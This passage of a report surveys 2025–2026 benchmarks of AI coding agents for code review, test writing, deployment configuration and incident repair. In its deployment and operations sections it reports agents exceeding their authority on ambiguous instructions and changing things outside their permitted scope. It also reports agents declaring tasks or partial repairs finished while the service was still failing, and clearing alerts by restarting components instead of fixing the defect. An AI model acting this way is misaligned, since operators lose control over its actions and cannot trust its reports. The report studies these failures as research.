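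*Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Code Review* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced an earlier benchmark, SWR-Bench, made up of 500 pull requests in which a reviewer's comment led to a change and 500 clean ones. It excludes pull requests whose defects the reviewers missed, the only kind that CR-Bench-v2 includes. The best system, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a recall of 23.2% and a precision of 16.7%, giving an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) of 19.4%. It did better on functional problems such as faulty logic, finding 40.7% of them. Precision was low partly because a valid comment counted as a false alarm if no human reviewer had made it.

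In both benchmarks, an AI judge decides whether two comments describe the same problem. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) replaces that judgement with tests. For each human comment in the benchmark, c-CRAB, a model wrote a test that fails on the original code and passes once the problem is fixed. A separate coding agent then revises the code based on the AI reviewer's comments. If the test now passes, the reviewer gets credit for identifying the problem.

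Claude Code passed 32.1% of the 234 tests, Devin 24.8%, PR-Agent 23.1% and Codex 20.1%. For 41.5% of the tests, at least one of the four tools passed, so using several tools helped but still left most of the problems unsolved. Zhang and colleagues list human reviewers at 100% because they kept a human comment only if the coding agent could pass the test after reading it, so that figure is not a measurement of human performance.

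The tests remove the need for a judge, but they can be too strict. In one case, a human reviewer asked for a text field with no length limit because users might need more space. Claude Code also noticed the 200-character limit and suggested raising or documenting it. It received no credit because the test checked for the field type the human reviewer had named. Most of the tests (192 of 234) inspect the text or structure of the code in this way without running it. On the 42 tests that do run the code, three of the four tools each passed 38.1%.

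Many of the comments that earned no credit were still worthwhile. Two people examined 92 of the tools' comments on six pull requests and considered 77 (84%) useful. Compared with human reviewers, the tools wrote more about unusual inputs and missing tests, and less about design, documentation and maintainability. On one project, for example, a human reviewer wanted a setting read the same way as elsewhere in the code. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the tools don't know such project customs. If they are right, missing information explains part of the gap, and written project rules should narrow it, but they did not test this.

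*Evaluating code review agents with ReviewBench* (Hollon, 2026) describes a benchmark from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. The benchmark gives AI reviewers access to the whole repository. Hollon selected 64 problems that trusted colleagues had caught in the company's own code. One was a database query that deleted a record without checking which customer owned it. To find this problem, an agent has to know a safety rule that holds across the project, which it could work out from the surrounding code. The strongest models still found only about 30% of the problems.

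A different prompt greatly improved one model's results. Hollon told GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, to work out what the change did, trace which other code depended on it and check each suspicion against callers and tests. With this prompt and a high reasoning setting, Luna reached an F1 of 0.32 on 20 of the tasks, higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored with the original prompt. Luna received no new tools or files, so lack of access can't explain its earlier weakness. It had tended to report a few findings and stop. Twenty tasks are too few to rank the models reliably, but the result suggests that some misses come from a poor review strategy, which is relatively easy to change.

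### Recognizing invalid comments

An AI reviewer is useful only if someone can tell its correct comments from its mistaken ones. A second model could in principle do this, and *CRJudgeBench* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can. Agents receive a pull request, the repository and one review comment, and must judge whether the comment's technical claims are correct. The test set has 229 valid comments and 130 invalid ones.

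The agents accepted most of the invalid comments along with the valid ones. Claude Opus 5 recognized 98.7% of the valid comments but caught only 11.5% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 caught 9.2%, and GLM-5.3, the best of the general-purpose models in the test, caught 20.8%. Opus 5 judged 67.1% of the comments correctly, while approving every comment would have been correct 63.8% of the time.

However, only 65 of the 435 invalid comments in the full benchmark are mistakes that real reviewers made. Pan and colleagues made the other 370 from valid comments by reversing a statement, replacing the name of a piece of code, or attaching the comment to the wrong place. An agent might approve an altered comment because it could tell what the reviewer meant, although it got credit if it explicitly pointed out and corrected the error. AI reviewers may make other kinds of mistakes, which could be easier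 or harder to catch. There is also no score for people who judged the comments without knowing how they had been made.

Pan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, which had caught 2.3% of the invalid comments before training. A stronger model that knew the right answers suggested what evidence to look for next, and the small model learned from these suggestions on 714 training comments. It then caught 37.7% of the invalid comments in the test set, more than any of the larger models, and still accepted 98.7% of the valid ones. The training comments contained the same kinds of alterations as the test comments, so some of the gain may not carry over to ordinary reviews. Even so, the result is evidence that present training methods can teach a model to check a technical claim.

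### Synthetic and real defects

Researchers can insert new defects into working code, as in mutation testing, instead of collecting old ones. They then know exactly what a reviewer should find, but scores on such cases can be misleadingly high. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, tested five models on 100 synthetic cases and 50 real pull requests. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 of 0.847 on the synthetic cases and 0.066 on the real ones.

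The synthetic cases were much easier. Each contained a familiar mistake, such as a missing check for an empty value. Their median diff was five lines long, compared with 117 lines for the real pull requests, many of which mixed several kinds of changes.

But the real cases also had a poor answer key. Each was a pull request that fixed a bug, and Kumar and colleagues automatically marked the lines it removed or changed as the location of a defect. The models apparently reviewed the fix itself, so they would have had little reason to report a bug it was already removing. Some of the marked lines may also have been changed only to tidy the code. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached an F1 of 0.364 on another set of 50 real pull requests, for which people had selected the comments in the key. Real reviews are harder than the synthetic ones, but the F1 of 0.066 probably exaggerates the drop.

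Kumar and colleagues consider diff size the main cause. For Claude Haiku 4.5, F1 was 0.657 on diffs of under 10 lines and 0.043 on diffs of more than 150. However, nearly all the diffs of under 50 lines were synthetic and all the longer ones were real, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of other differences between synthetic and real diffs.

Four of the five models found none of the performance defects, which included database queries with no row limit, and the fifth found 4.5%. The harm from these defects depends on the amount of data, which a diff rarely shows. All five were small or mid-range models from March 2026 or earlier, so newer agents may do better, especially if they can look up the size of a table.

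### Benchmarks published by vendors

Companies that sell AI reviewers publish many of the benchmarks, and the publisher's own product often comes first. Qodo's *AI Code Review Benchmarks* acknowledges this pattern, which also appears in Qodo's own test. Qodo inserted 580 problems into 100 pull requests, and its product scored highest, with an F1 of 60.1%.

A company's benchmark can favor its own product without any dishonesty. The company chooses the projects, the problems and the scoring rules, and is likely to value the kinds of problems its product was designed to find. Augment Code's *We benchmarked 7 AI code review tools on real-world PRs* reports the highest precision, recall and F1 for Augment's own reviewer. According to Qodo, Augment took 50 pull requests from a test by a competitor, Greptile, and added problems to the answer key by hand. The additions made the key more complete,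 but they also let Augment decide what counted as a problem.

A company can also adjust its product to the test. Qodo notes that CodeRabbit tuned its prompts for GPT-5.1 on failures from its own set of 25 difficult cases. That is a sensible way to develop a product, but the resulting score will overstate its performance on new code. And a company has little commercial reason to publish a comparison it loses.

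Answer keys written by models have a further bias. Entelligence's *The 2026 AI Code Review Benchmark* used Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 to write its answer key. Any defect that all three models miss will be missing from the key, and if a product uses one of them, its findings will tend to match the key.

The benchmarks from Greptile and Augment and one from Martian, a company that doesn't sell any of the ranked products, are all based on the same 50 pull requests. Any agreement between their rankings is therefore much weaker confirmation than agreement across three separate samples would be.

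GPT-5.2's scores differ considerably between benchmarks. In *Review Benchmark*, Factory, another company that sells coding agents, reports an F1 of 60.5% for the model on 50 pull requests with 167 known bugs. Even if every comment was correct, an F1 that high requires a recall of at least 43%. On CR-Bench-v2, the model found 33% of the defects with self-revision and 29% without. The two benchmarks differ in their code, their answer keys and the software around the model, so neither figure measures the model's reviewing ability alone.

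## Benchmarks of test writing

Test suites are easier to score than reviews, because a computer can run them on programs with known faults and count the faults they detect. Agents are good at writing tests that reproduce bugs someone has already reported. One system did this for 86% of the bugs in a standard Python benchmark. Agents do much worse when they have to work out for themselves what might go wrong. In a benchmark published in October 2026, the best agent's tests detected 55.5% of the planted faults.

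### Writing a test suite from a specification

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) uses 165 open-source command-line applications, including the database SQLite and the search tool ripgrep. For each application, an agent receives a specification of the program's behaviour, typically about 5,600 words long, and writes a complete test suite without seeing the program. The researchers run the suite on the real program and discard any test that fails, because it would reject correct work. They then run the remaining tests on mutants, which are altered versions of the program that each break one requirement in the specification. In a separate task, the agent writes the program from the same specification, and the researchers check it with a reference test suite.

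| Model | Mutants detected | Tests that pass on the real program | Reference tests that the agent's own program passes | Cost per test suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% | $0.14 |
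| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 |

The median application has 67 mutants. At these average scores, Claude Opus 5 would detect 37 of them, GPT-6 Astra 34, and GPT-5.6 Luna 13.

One of the applications, ast-grep, searches code for patterns. Its `run` command must accept several paths, but one mutant ignores the second path. Opus 5 wrote a test that detects the mutant by giving the command two files and checking both. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with only one file, which the mutant handles correctly. Egashira and colleagues often saw suites like this, which test the main function but leave out combinations of inputs and unusual cases.

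Sometimes a test uses the right input but checks the output too loosely. Another ast-grep mutant produces a script for the Zsh command shell when the user asks for an Elvish one, which is for a different shell. Opus 5's test requested the Elvish script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned certain commands, so the Zsh script passed.

### Effort and skill

Unclear specifications explain few of the mutants the agents missed. To check whether agents avoided some tests because they weren't sure what the program should do, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the working reference program along with the specification. The share of its tests that were valid rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of mutants it detected barely changed, from 37.7% to 38.1%. The experiment doesn't show whether Sol was unable to think of better tests or stopped too early.

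Other results suggest that Sol stopped too early. It spent about eight minutes on each suite, although the limit was six hours, and wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites contain. It also detected more mutants when it reasoned for longer, rising from 31.3% at the low reasoning setting, for $0.45 per application, to 46.5% at the highest setting tested, for $2.40. That is about six percentage points for each doubling of the cost. If the trend continued, detecting 90% of mutants would cost nearly $300 per application, though the gains could easily flatten before then. This part of the weakness is temporary, since the same model does better when it works longer.

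The agents also made little use of mutation testing, although their instructions said it would determine the score. They could have written a trial version of the program, put faults in it and checked whether their tests caught them. The researchers found signs that Opus 5 had tried making mutants for 33 of the 165 applications, but no signs that Sol had done so for any. A developer could tell an agent to make mutants, or show it the ones its tests had missed, as Otterson did in the pilot described earlier.

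But lack of effort can't explain all the misses. Opus 5's suites were only about 9% smaller than the reference suites. It wrote more than four times as many tests as Sol but detected only about one and a half times as many mutants. Its suites detected 54% of the mutants on their own and 59% when combined with those of Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agents seem to have trouble anticipating how a plausible program might go wrong.

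Salesforce's *VIBEPASS*, a benchmark of nearly correct solutions to programming-contest problems, isolates this difficulty. It gave twelve models from early 2026 or before programs they were told contained a bug, and asked for a test that would expose it. On average, 86.4% of the test inputs followed the rules of the problem, but only 61.3% of the tests exposed the bug. Errors in predicting the right output accounted for just two points of that gap, and the rest came from choosing inputs on which the program did not fail. When the models also had to decide whether there was a bug, their success rate fell to just under 50%.

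Newer models appear to be better at deciding what to test. In the test-writing part of Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, an agent gets a real codebase with some important tests missing and a request to test one workflow. Its tests must cover a list of behaviours written by experts. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 36.7% of the 90 tasks, Opus 4.8 49.6%, Opus 5 62.2% and Claude Fable 5.1, a newer Anthropic model, 67.0%. OpenAI's models improved less, from 44.4% for GPT-5.4 to 50.7% for GPT-6 Astra. The margins of error are five to seven points. Some comparisons may also be slightly unfair, because Scale Labs changed the tasks in July 2026 to stop models from looking up the solutions. Still, a 30-point rise in one company's models is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on what present training methods can teach.

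The most common failure in *SWE Atlas* was also a missing test, but writing more tests did not raise scores. Each new test has to fail when the graders remove the code in question, so a single irrelevant test can make the agent fail the task. TestSuiteBench has no such penalty, which may be why larger suites did better there. The requests in *SWE Atlas* are also deliberately incomplete, so an agent may sometimes omit a test because it can't tell that the expert wanted it.

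### What the reference suites can show

Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software that they cannot verify. The table seems to support this. Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra wrote programs that passed about 92% of the reference tests, but their test suites detected only about half of the mutants. However, the second measure is much stricter than the first.

The median reference suite has 679 tests. 73% of the mutants are each detected by exactly one of their application's reference tests, so a typical mutant passes more than 99% of the suite. The agents' own programs fail about 8% of the reference tests, or about 55 out of 679. The mutants therefore score higher than the agents' programs on the share of reference tests passed, the same measure that makes agents look like good programmers. Detecting such small faults is hard, and a program that fails 55 tests is unfinished. A more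 direct test of the conclusion would be to run each agent's test suite on the agent's own program and count how many of the real faults the suite finds.

Testing a program also involves more separate cases than writing it, whether a person or an AI does the work. A programmer can handle any number of paths with one loop, but a tester who can't see the code has to try no path, one path and several paths, each with different kinds of files, because a faulty program might fail on any of them. People would probably also score lower on testing than on writing programs, but TestSuiteBench has no human baseline.

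The reference suites score 100% only because the researchers discarded every mutant that did not fail the reference test it was designed to fail. An equally good suite written by someone else would miss some of these mutants, just as the reference suite would presumably miss some mutants designed to fail the other suite's tests. The highest score a strong, independent suite could reach is therefore unknown.

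The reference suites aren't human work either. A coding agent wrote them for an earlier benchmark, starting from each project's existing tests and observing what the program did. So agents without those advantages failed to reach a standard set by an agent that had them. Access to the program can't have mattered most, because it hardly helped Sol. The existing tests or the instruction to be extensive may have mattered more.

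The researchers did guard against mutants that are too narrow. A mutant that only one test detects might, for example, fail only when the user enters three particular domain names. They therefore told the agent that made the mutants to change the program's logic rather than single out specific inputs. The resulting mutant of hostctl, a tool for managing lists of network addresses, drops all but the first of three domains, whatever their names, which is a mistake a real programmer could make.

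The benchmark is easier than real work in one respect, because few projects have such detailed specifications. On 30 applications with substantial official documentation, Sol detected 25.5% of the mutants with the benchmark's specification but only 4.0% with the documentation. Much of that drop must come from missing information, since the documentation doesn't necessarily mention every behaviour that the mutants break.

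The closest comparison with human test writing comes from finished projects. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) analysed more than 200,000 test files written by people and agents. Agents' tests had about the same mix of strong and weak assertions as people's, but agents introduced more flaky tests, which pass or fail unpredictably, for instance because they use random numbers without fixing the starting value. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents rely heavily on mocks, which are simple stand-ins for real components. A test of the shop's discount that used a mock database could not reveal that the index build blocks the real one. Neither study measured how many faults the tests would detect.

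### Reproducing a reported bug

A bug report makes testing much easier because it describes what goes wrong. If a customer of the shop complains that an order of exactly €100 got no discount, the agent only needs to write the €100 test described earlier. Such a test should fail on the current code and pass once the bug is fixed. *SWT-Bench* (2024) scores agents this way on real bug reports from Python projects, using the developers' fixes. The agents can read and run the faulty code but do not see the fix.

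Scores on the 433 bugs in its human-checked set have risen quickly. *DPIAgent* (2026) lists bug reproduction rates of 17.8% for LIBRO, an early method, and 45.5% for AssertFlip, both using GPT-4o. A later method with Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 62.1%, and the OpenHands agent with GPT-5 reached 79.8%. DPIAgent, also with GPT-5, reached 81.8%, or 86.2% with an additional selection step.

The software around the model accounts for much of this progress. With GPT-5, success rates ranged from 34.9% for Aider, a coding tool, to 81.8% for DPIAgent. DPIAgent limits the model to searching and reading the code until it has written down the cause of the bug and a plan for the test. This restriction raised the success rate by 14 percentage points with GPT-5-mini but only two with Claude Opus 4.5, so stronger models seem to need it less. To choose a test, DPIAgent writes six candidates and three possible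 fixes, then prefers the candidate that fails on the original code and passes with the most fixes.

Many of the remaining failures look like ordinary mistakes. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) classifies 435 failed tests written by two small models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. The most common problems were mechanical errors, such as a wrong file path, and mistakes in carrying out the test, such as an unsuitable input. When the researchers added advice about the type of mistake to the bug report, 7 of 11 tests improved.

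Agents do better on Python bugs than on bugs in most other languages. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 340 tasks in eight languages. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 82.5% of the Python tasks, 52.5% of the C++ tasks and 65.3% overall. GPT-6 Astra scored 67.5% on Python, 45.0% on C++ and 56.5% overall. Models have probably seen more Python in training, but the C++ projects were also the largest, so the language may not be the main cause of the gap.

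Opus 5 wrote at least one test that failed before the fix and passed after it in 79.4% of the tasks. It lost 14 percentage points because another test still failed after the fix, which the rules forbid. For example, an agent wrote four tests for Catch2, a C++ testing tool, and all four passed after the fix. But they changed the combined output of Catch2's tests, so an existing test that compares this output with a saved copy failed. In another project, an agent wrote a test that reproduced the bug, then edited it to meet the project's style rules, and the edited test no longer reproduced the bug. Agents could catch both kinds of mistake by rerunning the relevant tests after their last edit.

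Average scores also don't show how much results vary between runs. Microsoft's *Test Generation* benchmark uses AL, a programming language for business software. GitHub Copilot with Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced 60.4% of the bugs on average, but only 37.6% in all five runs.

Agents score even higher at fixing bugs than at reproducing them. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had fixed 97.0% of the bugs in the human-checked part of SWE-bench, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* results. It reproduced 82.5% of the Python bugs in Kusama and colleagues' test. The two tests used different samples and software, and the model's training data may have included the public fixes. Still, the gap of about 15 points is much smaller than the gap in TestSuiteBench. This suggests that agents have more trouble thinking of unknown faults than writing test code.

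### Repairing code with self-written or supplied tests

If an agent's own tests were reliable, writing them should help it repair code. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) looked for this benefit in 5,000 attempts at SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the tasks and created new test files for 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and created them for 97.6%. When the researchers changed the instructions for four models to encourage or discourage new test files, the number of tasks each model solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

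The agents' test files contained more commands to print values than assertions, so the agents often used them to see what the code did rather than to check it. The agents could also run the projects' existing tests, which may have made new ones less necessary. But *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that in other projects, existing tests ran only 27.0% of the lines that agents changed in Python and 61.5% in Java. Where existing tests don't run the changed code, an agent's own tests could matter more than they did on SWE-bench.

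Salesforce compared three ways of repairing the contest programs. The model either had no test, received one that it had written in a separate step, or wrote one as part of the repair. On average, models did best with no test and worst when they wrote one during the repair. Many of the tests did not expose the bug and led the models to change the wrong thing.

The pattern was different when both tests exposed the bug. GPT-5.2 Codex did 16.9 points better with the test it wrote during the repair than with the supplied one, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a much weaker model, did 28.1 points worse. Salesforce suggests that a strong model benefits from finding and fixing the bug in one line of reasoning, while a weak one has too much to do at once. Since the supplied tests also came from the model, the experiment can't show whether tests written by humans would be better.

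Human-written and agent-written tests are difficult to compare fairly on SWE-bench. *TDFlow* (2025), for instance, describes a repair system that receives the human-written tests that the benchmark normally hides. Those tests also determine the score, so the system works from the exact tests it must pass. A fair comparison would give one group of agents human tests, let another write its own, and judge both with a third set that neither had seen.

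Tests can also filter fixes after an agent has written them. In the original *SWT-Bench* study, discarding fixes that failed the generated tests doubled the precision of SWE-agent, an early coding agent. Filtering reduces the number of wrong fixes that a person has to read, but it can't produce new correct ones.

### Auditing existing test suites

Agents can also look for gaps in tests that people already rely on. *UTBoost* (2025) describes a system that used a language model to write more tests for SWE-bench. The system found 36 tasks with inadequate tests and 345 wrong fixes that the benchmark had accepted. Correcting these errors affected 24.4% of leaderboard entries for the human-checked set and changed 11 rankings. Bug-fixing scores, including the 97.0% for Opus 5, may therefore include some faulty fixes counted as correct.

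This success is compatible with the low scores on TestSuiteBench. As in the AtCoder study, an auditor can work with many existing solutions, including a known correct one that shows what the output should be. An auditor is also useful if it finds only some of the gaps, while a new test suite has to cover everything.

Human designers overlook whole classes of faults too. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, audited the automatic checkers of two benchmarks in which agents operate everyday apps and business software. Abrich edited correct solutions by hand so that they omitted something, entered a wrong value or did something extra. AppWorld's checkers rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work, but accepted six runs that repeated an action, such as sending a coworker the same payment request twice. WorkArena's checker, when called once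 after submission, accepted all 36 runs that filled in a field nobody had asked for.

The checkers tested whether the requested change had happened, but not always whether anything else had changed. Abrich chose the edits after reading the checkers' code, so the counts don't show how common such gaps are. For AppWorld, adding one assertion per task type to count the new records was enough to reject all six duplicates.

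## Benchmarks of deployment and operations

In two benchmarks from autumn 2026, the best AI models completed 75% of deployment-configuration tasks and repaired 59% of failures in running systems. Similar scores would be respectable on a coding test, but a team running a live service needs nearly every attempt to succeed. There is the least evidence about releasing a change, which none of the main benchmarks tests from start to finish.

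### Building and configuring an environment

Before software can run, someone has to install the programs it depends on, build the code and write configuration files that determine how its parts start and connect. *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this work with 136 tasks. For example, an agent might receive the code for an inventory service and a specification requiring the service to report itself ready only while it can reach its database. The agent writes the configuration from scratch in 66 tasks and repairs a broken one in the other 70.

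To score a task, Ding and colleagues discard the system the agent has running and rebuild it from the agent's files alone. Programs then check that the system builds, that its parts start and stay ready, that it behaves correctly, and that it meets other requirements, such as not storing passwords as plain text. The system must pass every check.

Gemini 3.6 Flash completed 75.0% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 72.8%, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro 69.9% each, DeepSeek V4 Flash 66.2%, GPT-5.6 Luna 63.2% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 52.9%. The most common type of failure (110 of 313) was a system that built but did not start properly or stay ready. The models did much better at repairing configurations (82.0% on average) than at writing them from scratch (51.3%). This may be partly because the two sets of tasks differ, and partly because a broken configuration already contains much of the right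 answer. All seven models failed the same ten tasks. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, solved earlier versions of four of them, so some of the remaining difficulty is probably temporary.

A junior engineer completed 23 of 25 tasks by directing Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while Sonnet 5 on its own completed 18. With only one participant, the difference could be due to chance. It could also arise because Claude Code has more tools than the simple agent used for the main test. The comparison doesn't measure how well engineers do without AI.

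*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could get 51 pieces of research software, some more than ten years old, working on a new cloud machine. A hidden program then ran a short version of an experiment from the paper accompanying the software. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 51.0% of the tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro on 47.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 27.5%, Grok 4.20 on 11.8% and GPT-5.4 Mini on 7.8%.

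In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent ended the run itself instead of running out of time or steps, and in 60 of those 102 it reported success. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex installed the code for AdaLoRA, a method of adapting language models efficiently, tested it on a toy model and declared the task finished. But the paper's experiment needed a package that the agent had not installed and the toy test did not use. The agent had the paper and the code, so missing information doesn't explain the mistake, but the instructions asked only for a simple test, which may have encouraged weak checks.

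*DevOps-Gym* has 54 build tasks, such as moving a Java project from one build tool to another. Tang and colleagues counted a task as solved if the project built without errors and, where the agent had to add something new, the result passed its tests. They tried eight combinations of agent and model, and the best, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, solved 51.9%. Gaps in specialist knowledge accounted for 37% of the failures. The models date from 2025, so the score is a poor guide to current agents.

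### Releasing a change

Tang and colleagues left automated release pipelines out of *DevOps-Gym* because the pipelines depend on changing outside systems, which makes tasks hard to create and score. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It studied what agents do when an instruction is incomplete, and its 69 tasks include rolling back a release and sending more traffic to a canary.

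Each task had 32 versions, which differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target and how much damage a mistake could do. For example, one version might name the branch to delete, while another might call it only "the old one". The agents worked in isolated environments and could act without asking for permission. A program compared the state of the system before and after each run.

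The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek V4 in five combinations with three coding agents. Depending on the combination, the agent exceeded its authority in 27.0% to 46.3% of runs, by changing the wrong thing or doing more than the task required. It completed the task safely in 15.5% to 36.8% of runs, and in most of the others it changed nothing. The paper's headline figures of 55.8% to 67.8% cover only the runs in which the agent acted.

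Vague descriptions of the target reduced safe completion the most. When agents acted on an instruction that fully identified the target, they completed the task safely 67.9% of the time, compared with 8.6% for the vaguest descriptions. They were almost as likely to act when a mistake could spread through shared or live systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

If several branches fit the description "the old one", an agent cannot determine which one the user meant without asking. How often agents asked varied greatly by model. Agents running Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 38% to 45% of runs, and those running DeepSeek V4 did so in 1.7%. With Codex-5.1-mini, the rate was 31.8% inside Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, but 10.5% inside OpenCode, an open-source one. These differences suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce guessing. The study has no human baseline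 and did not include the strongest models of its time.

### Monitoring

*DevOps-Gym* has about 30 monitoring tasks, in which an agent observes a running program through standard system tools and has to name the problem, such as a memory leak, or report that there is none. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 was right in 20.6% of cases, and two other combinations of agent and model were never right. The most common mistake (37% of failures) was to take a single reading instead of watching the system over time. In another 26%, the agent answered before it had finished investigating. An instruction or a small script could make an agent take repeated readings.

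Agents did much better at setting up monitoring in *FDE-Bench*. These tasks can require an alert to go off when the researchers introduce a fault and stay silent while the system is healthy. The seven models completed 73.1% of the monitoring tasks on average, more than for the other main types of configuration, although Ding and colleagues had expected monitoring to be the hardest. The models were newer and the tasks were different, so the two benchmarks don't measure the same ability. But human engineers also rely on automatic alerts rather than watching a screen all day, so agents' weakness at watching a system directly may matter less if they can configure those alerts well.

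### Diagnosing and repairing failures

Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests only diagnosis. Agents receive saved records from 59 failures in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and list the components that caused each one. An agent that misses a cause scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of its listed components that are real causes. Scores are averaged over three attempts per task. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% at launch in May 2026. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol led with 56.2%, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*.

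When the benchmark launched, longer investigations did not produce better scores. Agents that kept looking tended to add to their list of causes either symptoms or the tool that had created the fault for the test. A real failure would not involve such a tool, so the second mistake is partly a product of the benchmark. In the original benchmark, Jha and colleagues' *ITBench* (2025), agents resolved only 11.4% of similar scenarios, but the tasks and scoring were different.

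*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on diagnosing and repairing 90 failures in live test systems, with three attempts at each. A language model graded the diagnoses against a checklist, and programs checked the repairs. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 60.7% of runs, and Codex with GPT-5.4 did so in 53.3%. When the researchers added minor, unrelated disturbances like those in any real system, the figures fell to 53.7% and 45.9%. Agents tended to pursue the first oddity they found.

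Thirteen of the problems involved kinds of failure that earlier benchmarks lacked. Without the added disturbances, Claude Code diagnosed and repaired these problems in only 28.2% of runs. In one problem, a disk occasionally returned read errors. Claude Code and Stratus, a specialist operations agent, blamed the application every time and never proposed checking the disk.

Agents still repaired the failure after 22% to 62% of wrong diagnoses, depending on the agent and conditions. Some agents applied a standard remedy for the symptom, and others kept trying until the problem went away. Weak checks can also make a repair look better than it is. Clark and colleagues report that in 8 of 18 *ITBench* repair problems, an agent could clear the alert by repeatedly restarting components, without fixing the defect.

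*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) checks repairs more strictly. Its 20 tasks involve failures in a workplace chat system, a business-management program and an online-shop platform. The agent has an hour. After it declares the repair finished, simulated users keep using the system for three minutes. The checks also restart the repaired component or trigger the fault again, and confirm that the data are intact and that the agent changed only what the task allowed.

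Across ten models and 3,000 attempts, GPT-6 Astra scored highest at 59.0%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.0% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 44.0%. The other seven scored between 25.6% and 39.3%. About two-fifths of the failures included a repair that did not last, and in a similar share the agent declared success while the service was still performing badly. In nearly a quarter, the agent changed something outside its permitted scope.

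The agents usually started well, taking their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 55% of runs they eventually took every action in the reference solution, but 41% of those runs failed. In about half of these failures, the service had not recovered, often because the fault had left a backlog or inconsistent records that the agent did not clean up. In nearly all the others, the agent broke a safety rule, for instance by fixing a limit and then raising it too far. In tasks with several faults, agents made 595 partial repairs and declared 549 of them complete.

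Fu and colleagues conclude that the agents' main difficulty is knowing when to stop, but waiting longer does not solve the problem. Among runs with a full set of correct actions, 71.7% passed if the agent declared success within two minutes of the last of those actions, compared with 18.6% if it took ten minutes or more. Agents that kept making changes also did worse than those that left the system alone. More reasoning raised the success rate only from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while more than doubling the cost of an attempt. In test writing, by contrast, more reasoning had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by about half. Besides more time to think, the agents seem to need better ways to check a repair.

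None of these three benchmarks has a human baseline, but Fu and colleagues cite one from *DBA-Bench* (2026), which tests the repair of live PostgreSQL databases. Human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the failures, and the best automated system repaired 17.9%. Fu and colleagues do not name the models behind that score, and newer models may do better. Still, the difficulty of the tasks can't explain a gap that large, because people succeeded on nearly all of them.

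### From one stage to four

*DevOps-Gym* also has 14 tasks in which an agent must repair a project's build, find a performance problem in the running program, fix the code and write a test for the fix. Tang and colleagues gave these tasks to Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 mini.

| Stage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the build | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| Identify the problem | 5 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
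| Fix the code | 3 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Write the test | 2 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| All four stages | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

The low scores on the separate stages are enough to explain the zeros, which Tang and colleagues attribute to an inability to plan across stages and carry information from one to the next. If Sonnet 4's successes were independent, it would complete all four stages with probability 9/14 × 5/14 × 3/14 × 2/14, or about 0.7%, which is 0.1 expected successes in 14 tasks. Errors add up so quickly that even an agent that succeeded 80% of the time at each stage would complete the chain only 41% of the time. The experiment therefore can't show whether agents have a separate difficulty with long chains.

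### Repeated success

The same multiplication applies to a team that releases software repeatedly. If each release succeeds independently with probability p, then n releases all succeed with probability pⁿ. The chance that twenty releases all succeed is 36% if each has a 95% chance of success, 82% at 99%, and 98% at 99.9%.

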